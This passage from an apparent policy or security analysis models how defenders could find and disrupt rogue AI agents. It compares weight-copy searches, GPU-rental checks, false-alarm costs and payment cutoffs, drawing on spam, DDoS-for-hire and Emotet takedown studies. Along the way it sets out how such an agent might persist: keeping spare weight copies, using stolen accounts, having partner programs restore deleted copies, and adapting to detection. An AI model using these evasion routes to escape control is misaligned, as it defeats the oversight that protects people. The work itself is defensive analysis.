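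Extra copies make it much harder to find them all, but they raise the chance of finding at least one. With ten copies, the searches have a 45 per cent chance of doing so within five years, and a copy that is found may lead investigators to the holder.

Repeated attempts can help either the holder or the defender. A holder who needs only one successful run will probably get it by trying again, unless being caught means losing something, such as the account, the money in it or the keys. But an agent that runs for a few hours each month has to pass the check every time, so the check will probably catch it eventually.

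Adding checks helps less if they all miss the same cases. Three independent checks that each stop 30 per cent of attempts would together stop 66 per cent. But suppose half of all attempts come from stolen accounts that pass every check, and each check stops 60 per cent of the rest. Each check still stops 30 per cent overall, but three together stop only 47 per cent, and no number of them can stop more than half. The 97 per cent in the table would fall to 50 per cent if the agent used the same kind of account for every restart.

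### False alarms and late action

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a rack of accelerators comes from a rogue agent. A check that stops 30 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other customers would raise about 333 false alarms for each rogue request it stops. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to rule out, at $50 an hour, that would cost about $2,800, compared with $8,300 in the earlier example of searching a whole cloud.

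The check is cheaper only because the example assumes that rogue agents are 1,000 times as common among these requests as rogue copies are among stored files. If fewer than about one request in 30,000 came from a rogue agent, false alarms would cost more per find for the check than for the storage search. Neither figure includes the cost of running the test. A $2 identity check on every request would add about $67,000 per find, so a provider would need another reason to pay for it, such as stopping customers with stolen cards.

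Defenders who find a copy in storage prevent all the harm it would have done later, whereas a shutdown may come after the agent has caused some. The share of harm a shutdown control prevents is therefore its chance of success multiplied by the share of the harm still to come. A control that stops 30 per cent of agents after they have done half their harm prevents 15 per cent of it, still well above the 6 per cent that the storage searches prevent. The searches do better only if the control typically stops agents after they have done more than 80 per cent of their harm. This could happen if a run lasts only an hour or two, but not if the check takes place before the agent starts.

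### Replacement cost as the test of a good target

A successful action achieves little if the holder can quickly undo it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011), a study of spam, measures the damage to a criminal business as the cost of replacing what it lost plus the income it misses in the meantime. Defenders can compare that damage with their own costs. Savage (2013), who co-wrote the study, recommends looking for the resource that is most expensive for the adversary to switch.

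The same test applies to the parts of an AI agent.

| What defenders remove | What the holder needs to replace it |
|---|---|
| A copy of public weights | another download |
| One of several copies of stolen weights | another upload from a surviving copy |
| The only copy of stolen weights | another theft |
| Agent state with no backup | possibly irreplaceable |
| A key for a hosted model | another working key |
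| A cloud account with an approved GPU limit | a new account and the provider's approval, which can take days |
| Money for a month on 16 H200s | about $54,000 |

The only copy of stolen weights or agent state is therefore an excellent target if defenders can find it. If other copies exist, the account and the money are better targets because they are harder to replace than the files.

### The banks behind spam

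Spammers who sell goods need someone to send the email, domain names, web servers, a way to take card payments and a supplier. Levchenko and colleagues examined most of this chain. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and identified the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam.

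Other parts of the chain were also concentrated, but they were cheap to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains, yet a new domain could cost less than a dollar and a rented server as little as $30 a month. A merchant account, which lets a shop accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider offering one in under five days. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks, but almost entirely within the same small group.

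This finding showed a weak point but didn't show what would happen if somebody attacked it. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before, and that much spam doesn't directly sell anything.

The test came when brand owners started buying from these sellers and reporting the merchant accounts to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales operations over two years and compared what happened after 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went out of use with what happened after 185 others did.

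| Next purchase from the same seller | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further successful purchase | 21% | 18% |

Most of the reported accounts disappeared within 30 days. Complaints forced many sellers to change banks but barely affected how many stopped selling. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's income to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million.

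Complaints worked better when one software company pursued every seller of its pirated products and then each new account they opened. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints had no working replacement, and several sellers announced that they were closing. Drug sellers held out longer. Some phoned new customers or asked for identity documents to screen out investigators, and many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. These precautions also drove away real customers. One person who advertised for a drug seller complained that only about 10 per cent of orders now went through. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy later described payment companies that shared blacklists to keep out test purchases.

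For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a merchant account is permission to rent a rack of linked accelerators. Both take time to get, and a provider can refuse either one. But Sarı's index lists 75 GPU providers, far more than the three banks, and a small agent can run on a gaming card that somebody already owns. Investigators found the banks by buying something, but a rogue agent may have nothing to sell. The complaints also cut off spammers' income, but an agent with stolen computing or enough money saved doesn't need income.

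### Seizures of attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites let customers flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 such sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) compared traffic before and after the seizures at two internet providers and a major exchange where networks connect. Traffic to the servers that attackers use to amplify their floods fell sharply, but attacks reaching victims did not fall significantly.

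A larger operation followed four years later. Police redirected visitors from the seized domains to a page run by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, who counted the visits for *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). The researchers also used four sets of attack records, one of them from the sites' own published totals.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
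| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | no clear effect |

The first wave did some lasting damage, since 23 services never came back and those that did received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits. The number of attacks still recovered, probably because new services opened or customers moved to others. The effect may also have been smaller than the table suggests, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Nine of the 11 services in the second wave had already returned once, so these were the most persistent operators. Police continued the campaign in December 2024, seizing 27 more services and arresting three operators.

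Action against payments has also hurt these businesses without closing them. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy studied leaked records from vDOS, a site that earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in two years. Researchers had posed as customers to find the PayPal accounts of nearly a dozen such services, and PayPal then seized the accounts and their balances. According to PYMNTS, vDOS's income fell from a peak of over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000. Vu and colleagues report that PayPal's account closures pushed these services towards cryptocurrency.

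If an agent's holder has several stored copies, replacing one is as easy as replacing a domain, so deleting a single copy may delay the holder by only hours. A website that changes domains also loses visitors, but an agent doesn't need customers to find its new address. Police also tried to frighten users with warnings and fake attack sites. Those tactics might deter a person who holds a dormant copy, but there is no evidence of how an agent acting alone would respond.

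### Emotet's return

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers, that its operators hired out to other criminals. Authorities from eight countries took over its infrastructure in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April they removed the malware from infected computers around the world. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet.

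*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) recorded new Emotet emails on 15 November. The operators had rebuilt Emotet with help from another botnet, TrickBot. Cisco Talos saw TrickBot's servers order computers they already controlled to download a new version of Emotet. TrickBot had survived an attempted takedown in October 2020, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues. In January, Mandiant analyst Kimberly Goody had warned that criminals could use TrickBot or another partner to rebuild Emotet, according to Computer Weekly.

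The takedown still kept Emotet activity low for almost ten months, and the new botnet at first sent less email than the old one. But criminals had strong reasons to bring Emotet back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who believed that the operators of Conti, a ransomware group, had greatly influenced its return. Emotet was also cheap to run. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over two years, while moving $10.5 million through a single currency platform. The infrastructure spending comes to about $21,000 a month, less than half the rent for one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 H200s.

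Partners could also bring back an AI agent. If another running program has the agent's files and working passwords, it can replace a copy that defenders have deleted. An agent that uses a hosted model could return much as Emotet did, but few infected computers could run an agent that carries its own large model.

Defenders can also cut off the orders and leave the copies in place. They did this to Conficker, an older botnet, by redirecting the traffic between infected machines and their controllers. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years later, despite extensive efforts to clean them. An AI agent may not need outside orders once it is running, so this approach would have to block whatever starts it.

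### Domains that wake up

Some criminals prepare replacements long before they need them. One of the attack-for-hire services seized in 2018 was back within three days on a domain that had been registered that June but not used. An old domain can also look more trustworthy than a new one, because it has had time to build a harmless record.

*Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) describes how the security company Palo Alto Networks looks for such domains when they come into use. Its system measures how often computers look up each domain and flags any that jumps from dormant (below the 75th percentile of activity) to highly active (the top 5 per cent) within a short time.

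In September 2021, the company's detector flagged about 26,000 domains a day for a sudden rise in traffic. Of these, 3.8 per cent were malicious, compared with 1.27 per cent of newly registered domains. Waiting for the rise in traffic therefore reduced the number of other domains for each malicious one from about 78 to 25. The company sells this kind of detection, and it counted a domain as malicious if even one outside security vendor had flagged it.

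A second test narrowed the list much further, to an average of two suspicious domains a day. It looked for bursts of traffic to machine-generated subdomains, a pattern from the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into many organisations through a software update. The attackers had registered their control domain in 2018 and left it mostly quiet for two years before its traffic rose about 165-fold. Liu and colleagues modelled the test on SolarWinds, so that attack can't serve as independent evidence that the test works. The test identified two domains used by Pegasus spyware, which had received about 15 requests a day until traffic jumped 56-fold in July 2021.

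Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, points out that its checks on new domains miss older ones, but that defenders get another chance to detect these when attack traffic begins. GPU providers could similarly look for accounts that suddenly start renting accelerators after a long period of inactivity. As with domains, most alerts would be false alarms. Providers would have to run this check themselves, because a security company can watch domain lookups across many networks but can't see who is using a provider's GPUs.

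An agent may adapt once it learns what defenders look for, as the drug sellers did. But traffic to a domain can grow gradually, whereas a large model needs nearly all its hardware at once.
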